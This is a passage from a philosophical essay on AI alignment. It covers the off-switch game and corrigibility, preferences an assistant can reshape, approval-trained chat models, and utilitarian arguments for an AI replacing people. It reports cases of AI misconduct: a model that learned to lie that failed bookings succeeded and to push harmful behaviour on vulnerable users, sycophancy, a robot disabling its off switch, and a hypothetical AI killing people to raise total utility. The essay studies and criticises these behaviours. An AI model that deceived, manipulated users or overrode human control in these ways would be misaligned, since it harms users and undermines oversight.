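Her behaviour is less informative about choices she has never faced. Nobody has offered to scan her brain and replace her with a copy, so her habits reveal little about whether she would agree. Her behaviour can also seem to put a limit on how much she values her life. Suppose Ana drives to see her brother, the visit is worth 1 point to her, and the drive carries a one in five million risk of death. A machine that reads her choice as a consistent trade-off will infer that her survival is worth at most five million points. If her death would let it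 produce more than that in other things she cares about, it would have a reason to let her die, or to kill her. Most people would deny that driving to see her brother shows she would accept death in exchange for enough of those other things. The same difficulty could arise for any theory that protects survival by counting it among a person's values.

The reply also assumes there is a θ to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that being unsure which utility function someone has is different from being unsure whether she has one at all. Ana may never have settled how much her opera matters compared with her brother's company, and there may be no common scale for comparing them. If Carlsmith is right that such choices partly create a person's values, there is no answer yet for the AI to estimate.

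Russell's other reply is that the machine should remain uncertain. He argues that certainty "decouples" the machine from the human, because once the machine knows its goal, nothing she does matters to it. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that an uncertain machine will also generally avoid changing things whose value it does not know, and will tend to widen the human's options. Killing a person removes all her options, so a machine with any real doubt about θ has a strong reason not to do it.

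This seems a good reply for the foreseeable future, because no machine is close to knowing everything Ana cares about. But the reply becomes weaker as the machine learns more about her, because each thing it learns removes some of the doubt that made it ask. Designers could keep the machine artificially unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful. In their model, the human gains most when the machine is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants.

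The AI also has to be uncertain about the right thing. It could be very unsure which theatre Ana would like and still be quite sure that she does not need to be there. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which programmers' mistakes in specifying the possible reward functions remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. If every θ the programmers allowed for left out Ana's survival, nothing she did could teach the AI that her survival mattered.

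Even an AI that is appropriately uncertain about what Ana wants might not ask her. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Ana's AI, for example, might learn from her diaries exactly what she would have said, without giving her a chance to say it.

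A machine can defer to people for reasons other than uncertainty about what they want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine a few separate goals that, in a version of the off-switch game, are enough to make it accept correction. *The Oversight Game* describes this approach as ranking the goals in strict order, without requiring the machine to be uncertain about people's preferences. A machine designed this way would not stop deferring to Ana just because it had learned what she wanted.

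### Putting the four questions to the model

Whether Ana continues to exist depends on what θ contains and, for a while, on how much the machine still has to learn from her. The game has no separate way to represent who she is, so a perfect replica with the same θ who behaved as she would could take her place without changing the mathematics. Parfit would not be much troubled by that. But if Ana thinks the scanner would kill her, her objection counts in the game only if θ includes it.

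Ana decides only while the machine estimates that her choice will be better than its own. Anything that revealed θ equally well could replace her as a source of information. She is harder to replace as the person whose reward counts, because the score stays tied to her θ, so replacing her with someone easier to please would not in itself raise it. The assistance game is therefore better than a measure of how satisfied the people in the house are, but it does not protect Ana if her θ would be better satisfied without her.

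The original game cannot represent whether changes to Ana's values are her own, because θ never changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences vary from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence it. They also prove basic limits on what an assistant can learn if preferences may respond to earlier rounds. Real people's preferences do respond to whoever serves them, and an assistant that made Ana more predictable would have less reason to ask her anything. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists as an open problem how to keep AI systems from having an incentive to make people easier to satisfy.

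## Chat assistants and preferences shaped by the system

The original assistance game does not cover systems that give a person new values and then score well by satisfying them. Parfit described a similar case in 1984, involving a drug instead of a machine. Engineers now have a mathematical model of the problem, and several studies of chat assistants bear on whether training on users' approval makes assistants more likely to behave this way.

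### Parfit's drug

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), Parfit imagines a man who promises to improve your life and then gives you an injection that makes you an addict. Every morning afterwards, you want another dose more than almost anything else. Neither the desire nor the injections are pleasant or painful. The desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour for a dose, but you never do, because the man keeps you well supplied. You spend the rest of each day as you do now.

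Whether he has benefited you depends on how a theory of well-being counts desires. A *Summative* theory adds points for each fulfilled desire and subtracts points for each unfulfilled one, with stronger desires counting for more. You did not want to become an addict and you will always regret it, but that wish and that regret may be much weaker than the desire you have each morning. Suppose the original wish counts for 100, the regret for 1 a day, and each morning's desire for 10. You lose 100 at the start and gain 9 a day, so you are ahead by the twelfth morning, and the total keeps growing for as long as you live. The theory therefore implies that the man benefited you, which Parfit finds implausible, as most people would.

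Ignoring the morning desires because you would rather not have them does not work as a repair. Someone in severe pain strongly desires to be out of it, and he would rather not have that desire either. If such desires did not count, severe pain could not be bad for him, which is absurd.

Parfit favors counting only *global* preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Before the injection you would prefer not to become an addict, and afterwards you would prefer to stop being one. The morning desires get no separate weight, because you already took them into account when you formed these preferences. Counting only global preferences also avoids another odd result of adding up satisfied desires, that an endless life barely worth living would be better than fifty superb years. Most of us would prefer the fifty years, whichever of the two lives we had.

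The reply works so well here because the drug doesn't change how you see your own life. A stronger drug could make you glad to be an addict, much as the Super Happy People's bargain would have left humans glad of it. Parfit discusses people who would be content with either of two choices, but his example is harmless. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would not regret either. If he would be only mildly glad of the party but very glad of the play, he says, the play gives him the better evening. Comparing choices this way seems sensible for evenings, but it doesn't protect you from someone who can decide how glad you will be. The stronger drug could make you more enthusiastic about addiction than you would ever have been about an ordinary life.

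### Which values do the scoring

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, 2024) puts this problem into the mathematics that engineers use to train AI systems. *Influenceable preferences* are preferences that the system serving them can change. In the model, θ is everything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, including her beliefs and emotions. Each action by the system can change both θ and the state of the world, s. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same person can score an event differently when θ changes.

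A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation. It is optimal *with respect to* a particular θ if it gives the highest expected total of R_θ over the whole period. That θ scores every step, even when the person has different values at that step. Sometimes no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem *normatively ambiguous*, because someone must choose which θ to score by before calling a policy optimal.

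Suppose Nadia spends each evening either painting or scrolling through short videos, and always does what her assistant suggests. At first she values an evening of painting at 10 and an evening of scrolling at 2. From the day after her first evening of scrolling, she values painting at 1 and scrolling at 12. Painting does not change her values. The assistant can suggest painting for ten evenings or scrolling for ten.

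| Values that do the scoring | Ten evenings of painting | Ten evenings of scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Her original values | 100 | 20 |
| Her influenced values | 10 | 120 |
| The values she has on each evening | 100 | 110 |
| The values she has at the end | 100 | 120 |

In the third row, the first evening of scrolling is worth only 2, because she still has her old values, and the other nine are worth 12 each. Over five evenings the plans would tie at 50, and over any longer period scrolling scores higher. In the fourth row, each plan is scored by the values she would have after following it. Only her original values favour painting.

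Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods resemble the last two rows. Recommender systems that plan ahead usually count clicks, which reflect what a user wants at the moment of clicking. Developers of chat assistants usually ask people to compare answers after reading them, when the answers have already had any effect they will have.

Scoring everything by a user's original values would protect Nadia's painting, but it can go badly for other users. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 before he believes in them and at +100 afterwards. If he is already a believer when the system learns his values, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he drifts away. In a case they adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that scored everything by his original ambition would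 push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he was miserable and no longer wanted it.

The same numbers can also describe either good or bad influence. Many people enjoy the violin little at first and a great deal later. If the example were about violin lessons instead of scrolling, the table would be exactly the same, but it would describe a successful teacher. Carroll and colleagues show this with a different example and conclude that the mathematics sometimes cannot determine the right standard. The difference seems to depend on whether Nadia asked for the lessons, knew roughly what they might do to her and could stop, none of which is included in her scores.

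Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be much use. They treat extrapolated volition, one of the eight, as a way of declaring one set of values correct, which means somebody has to decide which set that is. The most cautious standard allows a policy only if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing, by every set of values θ the person could have. Moving any of Nadia's evenings from painting to scrolling is worse by her original values, and moving one from scrolling to painting is worse by her influenced values, so the assistant may not change anything, however she would have divided her evenings without it.

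They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. That is some comfort, but a friend usually has much less power over what you come to want than a company whose product you talk to every day.

### Training a model on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a chat model directly on its users' ratings. They started with a small model that already behaved safely in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards the answers that users liked, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

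In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to react badly when told, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.

The most worrying result came from therapy-like conversations. The researchers arranged for only 2 per cent of users to reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to identify these users from their descriptions and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions made the 2 per cent sound gullible or dependent, but Williams and colleagues report that the result held without that hint. The model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before.

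Attempts to prevent this only partly worked. When another model screened out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but sometimes improved the test scores.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm. In the smoking case, the simulated users enjoyed themselves after taking the bad advice, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that a model can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are. It also provides limited evidence about changing values, because the person with a drug problem already wanted encouragement and the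 traveller did not know that her booking had failed. Only the undecided smoker's case is close to Nadia's.

Something similar happened with real users after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*). The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people or agreed with them too readily. OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had withdrawn the update. According to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), a copy of the announcement on the company's user forum, OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI later concluded it should test for behaviour problems as it would for any safety risk.

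This is the company's own diagnosis, and a version that lasted a few days could hardly show whether users came to want different things. As a remedy, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help if people eventually tire of flattery or find that it has harmed them. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about clickbait, which gets clicks at first but later loses readers' trust. But giving weight to long-term satisfaction doesn't help Nadia, because by the end of the month she is more satisfied than she would have been with painting, and the gap grows every evening.

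### Flattering advice about quarrels

The best experimental evidence about real people concerns advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models' answers with human ones. On average, the models endorsed the asker's actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. They also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

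Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with either a flattering model or a critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, and the effects were larger. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made no significant difference to either effect.

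Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that participants in the live conversations preferred the flattering model. They rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. They described it as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical model. Users may not be reliable at noticing the problem, because those who were being flattered often thought they were getting an outside view.

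The researchers compared two extremes, instructing one model to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and the other to treat it as morally unacceptable. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect how unpleasant it is to be reprimanded eight times. The study also measured people's intentions immediately after a single conversation, not what they later did. In the live experiment, nobody established who had been right in the quarrel, so some participants may have needed to apologise less. The results are still good evidence that flattering advice shifts people's judgement of themselves, and that people will not rate such advice lower at the time.

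### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of ordinary use, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The team includes researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

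This definition differs usefully from value satisfaction. A woman who values close friendships may see her situation clearly and do everything she can, yet still live too far from her friends to see them. Her values are not satisfied, but she is not disempowered. The definition also does not fully capture authority as Darwall understands it. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself, so a woman who left every decision to an assistant that always chose as her values required would not count as disempowered. Whether she had lost anything would depend on whether she chose the arrangement and could end it.

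A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common serious problem, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Some of these users believed they were under surveillance or had a divine mission, and Claude told them they were right. At least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software.

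Signs that harm had occurred were rarer, appearing in 0.048 per cent of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions. In the second group, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote and regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". At the extreme, some users asked permission for ordinary decisions, or asked whether to shower or eat first.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average where there were signs that users had judged or acted against their own values.

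The rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that the classifier came within one level of the human rating over 95 per cent of the time, but there were only four levels, from none to severe. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not see what happened to users afterwards. Among conversations that users rated, potential disempowerment became more common during 2025, but people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the change came from the models, the users, or what users felt able to disclose.

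### What a thumbs-up measures

A thumbs-up is a crude record of what anyone wants, so these ratings are weak evidence that satisfying people's values can conflict with their interests as persons. The advice went against the values of the people who regretted their messages, and their ratings reflected this once they had seen the results. Those who came to believe in a conspiracy rated the conversation highly because they thought they had learned the truth, which they presumably care about. Someone who talks herself out of apologising to her sister may still want to stay on speaking terms with her more than she wants to be right.

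In all these cases, the rating captured the person's stated values at one moment, and the answer probably frustrated her reflective values. The studies therefore show that approval is a bad measure of values and risky to train on, but not that someone could have all her values satisfied and still be wronged.

Nadia could be such a case. On the tenth evening, her enthusiasm for scrolling accurately reflects what she now values, and there may be no fact that would change her mind. If the assistant wronged her, it did so by the way it gave her those values. None of the studies observed anything like this. To look for it, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, compare them with users of a different assistant, and ask both groups at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome.

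### Written rules and conflicting instructions

As Sharma and colleagues note, companies now often supplement ratings with training examples generated from written principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a Model Spec. Unlike ratings, a written rule can require an assistant to leave a decision to the user even when she would have rated a firm instruction more highly.

It is less clear how well such rules withstand pressure from ratings. OpenAI's announcement describes the Model Spec as its starting point and users' ratings as a way to teach the model to apply it, and that process produced the sycophantic update. In one attempt at screening, Williams and colleagues gave the screening model a list of principles like a constitution, but none of their methods was clearly the best. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, a program that scores answers during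 training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over, and used the preference model to choose among up to 32 answers to each. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the full set, so the preference model offered little protection, though it did better than raw ratings would suggest.

A rule that an assistant must respect both a user's long-term interests and her decisions will sometimes require incompatible actions. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who is ill and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order her a burger. Her health and her earlier decision are reasons to refuse, but her present decision is a reason to order. The best course is probably to remind her of what she said and then order the burger,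 since she is an adult choosing her own dinner. But she could fairly complain that she asked the assistant to refuse because reminders do not work on her.

In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of the story, the assistant has spent the intervening months soothing Alice's worries about her health because that made her more satisfied. This changes the answer, since the assistant partly caused her new request. Refusing the burger would not put this right, but Alice has a claim to know what happened and to reconsider without the soothing.

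### Managing how people change

One response is to make people's changing preferences the main subject of alignment. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that preferences come in layers, from passing urges to goals, identity and lasting values, and that people partly form them by acting and by using tools. For example, people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. People also judge the same medical treatment differently depending on whether they hear its survival rate or its death rate.

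If this is right, no assistant can avoid influencing Nadia's preferences. Even the order in which it lists painting and scrolling may affect them. Carroll and colleagues' most cautious standard compares each policy with what would happen if the system did nothing. That standard is hard to apply to an assistant that people use every day, because the assistant has no obvious way to do nothing.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that alignment should govern how preferences develop. It should limit manipulation and ensure that people's values stay coherent, rest on accurate beliefs and are ones they endorse on reflection. They point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose, and that most people accept this.

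The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy, which they describe as a control problem over the paths that people's preferences take. A control system needs someone to choose its target, just as a thermostat needs someone to set the temperature. Reflective endorsement is meant to leave that choice to the user, but it is a weak check if the assistant has also shaped how she reflects, as Akon's case showed. Schools also shape how pupils reflect, but they are at least open to public argument, and pupils eventually leave.

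Nadia could keep more control. She might tell the assistant at the start that she wants to learn the violin and does not want to give up painting, and it could tell her when its suggestions were making her paint less. She might then decide that she prefers scrolling, but she would have noticed the change while she could still refuse it.

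## Replacing people with others who are easier to satisfy

Nadia's assistant raised its score by changing her preferences to ones that were easier to satisfy. A system that is allowed to count the preferences of anyone who exists could get the same result by killing Nadia and creating someone who already had those easier preferences. An assistance game doesn't reward this as long as the score stays tied to Nadia's own θ. But a system that serves a whole town has to combine many people's scores, and the simplest way is to add them up. *Preference utilitarianism* is the moral theory that the right act is the one that leaves the greatest total of satisfied preferences, minus frustrated ones, no matter who has them.

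### Pigs, receptacles and people

*Replaceability* is the claim that creating a new life makes up for ending another if the new one is at least as satisfied. The idea began as a defence of eating meat. The essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". Meat eaters cause pigs to be killed, but also cause pigs to be born that would not otherwise exist.

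Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, a chapter on killing animals, argues that anyone who wants the greatest total of happiness must accept such replacement in principle. On that view, sentient beings are like receptacles for something valuable, and it does not matter if one breaks so long as its contents are transferred to another without spilling. Singer warns against taking the metaphor too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist apart from someone who feels it. This caveat does little for the individual who dies, since any other being who felt as much pleasure would be an adequate replacement.

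The argument is hard to limit to farm animals. Singer points out that if only the amount of happy life mattered, we should remove nearly all humans to make room for a much larger number of small, happy animals. The argument would also allow parents to order a clone of each baby, engineered never to develop beyond an infant's mind, and have it raised happily and later killed for its organs. Like pigs raised for bacon, the clones would not exist without the demand for their bodies.

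Applied to people and their preferences, the argument has six steps:

1. The right act is the one with the best outcome.
2. The best outcome is the one with the greatest total of satisfied preferences, minus frustrated ones.
3. Satisfying a new person's preferences adds as much to the total as satisfying an existing person's equally strong preferences.
4. A death reduces the total only by the satisfaction the person would have had and by the preferences it frustrates, such as her wish to live.
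5. Sometimes an agent could create new people whose satisfaction would exceed that loss, but only by killing the people who are here now.
6. In such a case, unless some other act would do better still, it is right to kill and replace them.

### How many replacements it takes

Suppose eight people live in a house run by an AI. Each would score 6 for satisfaction over the rest of her life, for a total of 48. The AI could kill them painlessly in their sleep and create eight people who worry less and would score 9 each, for a total of 72.

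These figures leave out that the eight want to live. Let w be the penalty for each death. Replacement now gives 72 − 8w, which is more than 48 only if w is below 3. Choosing a larger penalty would not protect the eight, because the AI can create more people to offset it.

| Replacements, at 9 each | Total before penalties | Replacement wins if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72 | 3 |
| 20 | 180 | 16.5 |
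| 100 | 900 | 106.5 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,119 |

The replacements outweigh the loss when 9n is greater than 48 + 8w, so enough of them can outweigh any finite penalty. If w is 1,000, 895 replacements are enough. They do not have to be more satisfied than the people they replace, since 8,049 of them would be enough at a score of 1 each. A house could not hold that many people, but an AI that could run minds as software might be able to create them.

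Averaging the scores would not save the eight either, since 9 is also a better average than 6. An infinite penalty for a death would save them, but then the smallest risk of one would outweigh everything else, so the AI could never let anyone drive to see her brother.

### Debts and journeys

Singer tried for many years to show that people are not replaceable even if some animals are. A self-aware being can want to finish her studies, have children or go on living, and killing her frustrates those wishes. An animal that is conscious only of the present has no such wishes. He thinks that, as far as its awareness goes, dying in its sleep and being replaced by another animal is no different from falling asleep and waking up. One commentator replied that even a cow walking towards greener grass wants something she must stay alive to get.

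The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that the exemption would work for people. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, he asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?" The twenty replacements outweigh the penalty w in this way.

Singer answers that creating a preference in order to satisfy it is not in itself a benefit. We give water to thirsty people, but we do not make people thirsty because there is plenty of water. He compares a new preference to a debit in a ledger, and satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. On this view, the twenty replacements contribute nothing at best, instead of 180. The view also explains why it is wrong to have a child who will be miserable but not obligatory to have one who will be happy.

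Because everyone has some unsatisfied preferences, the ledger implies that every life leaves a small debt and that it would have been better if none of us had been born. In the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993), Singer thought this showed that the ledger was inadequate as it stood. It might work if a life could clear its debt by being just worth living, but he found that a little ad hoc. By 2011 he had returned to the ledger and added a second kind of value, which good lives have whether or not anyone prefers them. He imagined a universe full of love, knowledge and great art, whose inhabitants do not get everything they want, and thought it obviously better than a universe with no sentient life.

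In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) argues that this addition again implies that people are replaceable. If the good things in a new life can outweigh its frustrated preferences, then enough of them can also outweigh an existing person's frustrated wish to live. If they can never outweigh a frustrated preference, then having children is wrong after all.

He also thinks the ledger misdescribes ordinary desires. It fits some cases of thirst, which we need to quench only if we are going to stay alive. Other desires give a person a reason to stay alive, as Ana's wish to finish her opera may. We acquire desires of this second sort as we grow up. If satisfying them only cleared a debt, getting what we want would never be positively good for us.

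In a comment on Singer's chapter, Leslie Francis made the simpler point that larger credits can outweigh a debit. Singer replied that he had meant only that creating an equally good life does not make up for killing someone (National Humanities Center, 2011). He conceded that he had not shown it is always wrong to kill one being so that another with a much better life can replace it. This concession may apply to the eight people in the house, since their replacements would be 50 percent more satisfied.

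The 1993 edition of *Practical Ethics* also compares a life to a journey. Singer imagines planning a trek to a monastery near Mount Everest. He would be slightly disappointed if Nepal banned tourists while he was still toying with the idea, but he would lose much more if the ban came after he had bought his ticket and walked most of the way. Declining to create someone is like preventing a journey that nobody has planned, whereas killing her partway through life wastes the hope and effort she has put into it. Her death may be less of a tragedy near the end of life, when she has done most of what she could.

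This captures part of what is wrong with killing Ana in the middle of her opera. But it does not explain why one interrupted journey should count for more than twenty completed ones, so Hart's question remains unanswered. It also poorly protects people whose plans are going to fail. *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?* (Zuolo, 2016) quotes the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke's argument that if killing is wrong because it prevents future fulfilment, then ending a strong preference that would have been frustrated anyway prevents something bad. An AI that knew nobody would ever stage Ana's opera could count her death as sparing her the disappointment.

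Singer later gave up preference utilitarianism for *hedonistic* utilitarianism, which counts pleasure and pain. In a 2014 book, which Zuolo quotes, he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek wrote that for a hedonist, self-awareness is "not intrinsically significant". They argued that killing humans is generally worse than killing animals partly because of side effects, such as the grief of those close to the victim and the fear of others who might be next. Zuolo objects that the theory still cannot rule out killing people in secret. The problem is worse if an AI replaces everybody on the same night, because nobody is left to grieve or be afraid.

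McMahan thinks that switching from one kind of utilitarianism to the other makes no difference to whether people are replaceable. Either kind allows replacement if and only if it counts benefits to the people whom the act creates.

### Counting only people who exist anyway

On what Singer calls the *prior-existence view*, we should do the best we can only for those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. In the house example, the replacements' 180 therefore does not count. Killing the eight loses 48 and gains nothing, however many new people the AI could create.

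Singer rejects this view because of a pair of cases from Parfit. One woman is three months pregnant and could take a harmless pill to spare her child a disability. Another could avoid the same disability in her child by waiting three months to conceive. Neither does so, and both children have lives worth living. Singer and Parfit think the women have acted equally badly. But the second woman's child has no complaint, because if her mother had waited, a different child would have been born instead.

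The same thing happens on a larger scale with climate policy, as Singer points out. If a society keeps burning cheap fuel, that changes where people travel, whom they meet and which children they have. The people living in a damaged world centuries later would therefore not have existed if their ancestors had chosen differently. On the prior-existence view, it is hard to see what those ancestors did wrong. On this view we also have no reason, apart from effects on others, not to create someone whose whole life would be misery.

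These cases show that possible people matter in some way, but not that creating them makes up for killing actual people. McMahan notes that each woman will have one child whatever she does, whereas an agent who decides against replacement creates nobody. He compares saving a twenty-year-old, who will then live to eighty, with creating someone who will live to sixty. Both acts give somebody sixty years of life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do them.

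The prior-existence view also fails to protect the eight once their replacements exist. Suppose the AI has already created twenty people for some other purpose, as CelestAI created companions for its residents. If killing the eight would free enough resources to raise each of the twenty by 3, the twenty would gain 60 and the eight would lose 48. Everyone involved already exists, so the view no longer rules out the killing, and neither would a penalty of less than 1.5 per death.

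### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls traced results like this to the way utilitarians add up benefits. A woman may sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health next year, because she will be the one who enjoys it. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if one impartial spectator felt everybody's desires and could trade them off like his own. But the people who bear the losses are often not the people who get the gains. Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the difference between persons, which philosophers call the *separateness of persons*.

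In the house, each of the eight loses 6 and none of them receives the 9. If the AI leaves them alone, nobody is worse off, since people who never exist do not miss out on anything. This makes the original case for replacement weaker than the case for the trade-offs Rawls had in mind, where someone who exists gets the benefit.

A utilitarian can reply that she knows people are distinct, but thinks a benefit matters equally whoever gets it. Parfit gave her some support by arguing that, on his reductionist view, the boundaries between lives are less deep than we suppose and may matter less when we distribute benefits. But the eight have no psychological connection to their replacements, so his view gives them no reason to be consoled.

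The separateness of persons explains why a larger total does not answer the eight people's complaint, but we need another principle to decide when, if ever, other people's needs could override that complaint. Most people who accept the separateness of persons would still send the only lifeboat to five swimmers rather than to one.

### Killing everyone

For decades, philosophers pressed a similar objection mainly against *negative utilitarianism*, the theory that we should minimise suffering and give no weight to happiness. Critics argue that this theory would make it right for anyone who could kill everybody painlessly to do so. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that ordinary utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable. In the case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill every sentient being on the planet and replace them with sentient machines or other new beings,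 so that total well-being is slightly greater. Ordinary utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if the Earth were already a paradise without suffering.

In some cases, ordinary utilitarians would have to kill everyone and negative utilitarians would not. Suppose the present population would have 88 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, while their replacements would have 132 and 60. The balances are 48 and 72, as in the house example, so ordinary utilitarianism favours replacement. If these were the only two options, a negative utilitarian would leave everyone alive, because replacing them would add 20 units of suffering.

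Knutsson adds that killing to prevent suffering generally seems less objectionable than killing to create happiness, and gives the example of putting down an injured animal. This seems right about the animal, but the example does little to justify killing people who want to live. He also denies that any experience is positively good. Few readers will accept this, but his comparison of the two theories does not depend on it.

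Some utilitarians find replacement attractive. Knutsson quotes Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot and asks why we would not step down for beings with far better lives than ours. Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual change in mind. Humans who chose to leave the world to such successors would be exercising their authority, but they could not step down on behalf of people who refused.

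A common defence is that killing everyone would not have the best results. An AI designed to replace humanity might fail, and could fill the universe with suffering or leave it empty, so careful and peaceful development seems better. Knutsson finds this plausible, but notes that an agent might one day be confident enough to go ahead. Ana had the same problem in the off-switch game, where she was protected only as long as the machine was uncertain.

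Utilitarians also have reasons to cooperate. People with different values usually get more of what they want by compromising, and hardly anyone would work with a person known to be willing to kill them all. Knutsson describes a more unusual argument, which depends on the universe being very large. If I decide to kill everyone here, that is some evidence that agents elsewhere who reason as I do will do things I would hate. The first is a good reason for anyone who needs partners, but an AI powerful enough to ignore everyone on Earth would not need them. The second is speculative, and eight billion lives would depend on it.

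Utilitarians sometimes add that we get better results by training ourselves to follow ordinary moral rules than by calculating consequences. Knutsson answers that this doesn't change what makes an action right, so killing everyone could still be right even if a well-trained person would never do it. And if a utilitarian should ever calculate, a decision about the whole future is an obvious time.

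McMahan thinks the only adequate reply requires giving up utilitarianism. He holds that a person's interest in living is much stronger than any reason to create someone else, but that enough new people could still outweigh it. He therefore adds a constraint against killing anyone who has not made herself liable to be killed. The constraint is not absolute, so replacement could be permissible in principle under extreme conditions, but he believes it never is in practice.

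A sufficiently powerful AI might bring about those conditions. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith compares utilitarianism with Clippy, an imagined AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. He argues that a utilitarian with enough power would, in theory, also kill everyone, because the atoms in human bodies could produce more pleasure if arranged differently. Maximising something better than pleasure would not help, since the people who happen to exist are unlikely to be the most efficient way of producing that either. Carlsmith thinks we should also give weight to what others want and respect the boundaries of what is theirs.

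He acknowledges that rights face the same problem if they give way when the stakes are high enough. Suppose nobody may kill the eight unless doing so would produce at least a million good lives. An AI that could settle billions of galaxies would pass that threshold, and it could pass any higher one by settling more. A rule that counted only lives saved, not lives created, would avoid this. It would still permit killing the eight to rescue a million existing people. Many of us could accept that, so long as the AI had not itself created the million and put them in danger.

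## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

The eight people in the house could have told the AI that they wanted to live. Doctors often have to treat patients who can't say what they want, and a good guess may then be the best anyone can offer. Medical ethicists disagree about whether a machine should make that guess, and about what is missing when the guess is right.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who collapses at home when her heart stops. An ambulance crew revives her, but lack of oxygen has badly damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no *advance directive*, a document in which people say how they want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide. Her husband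 and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

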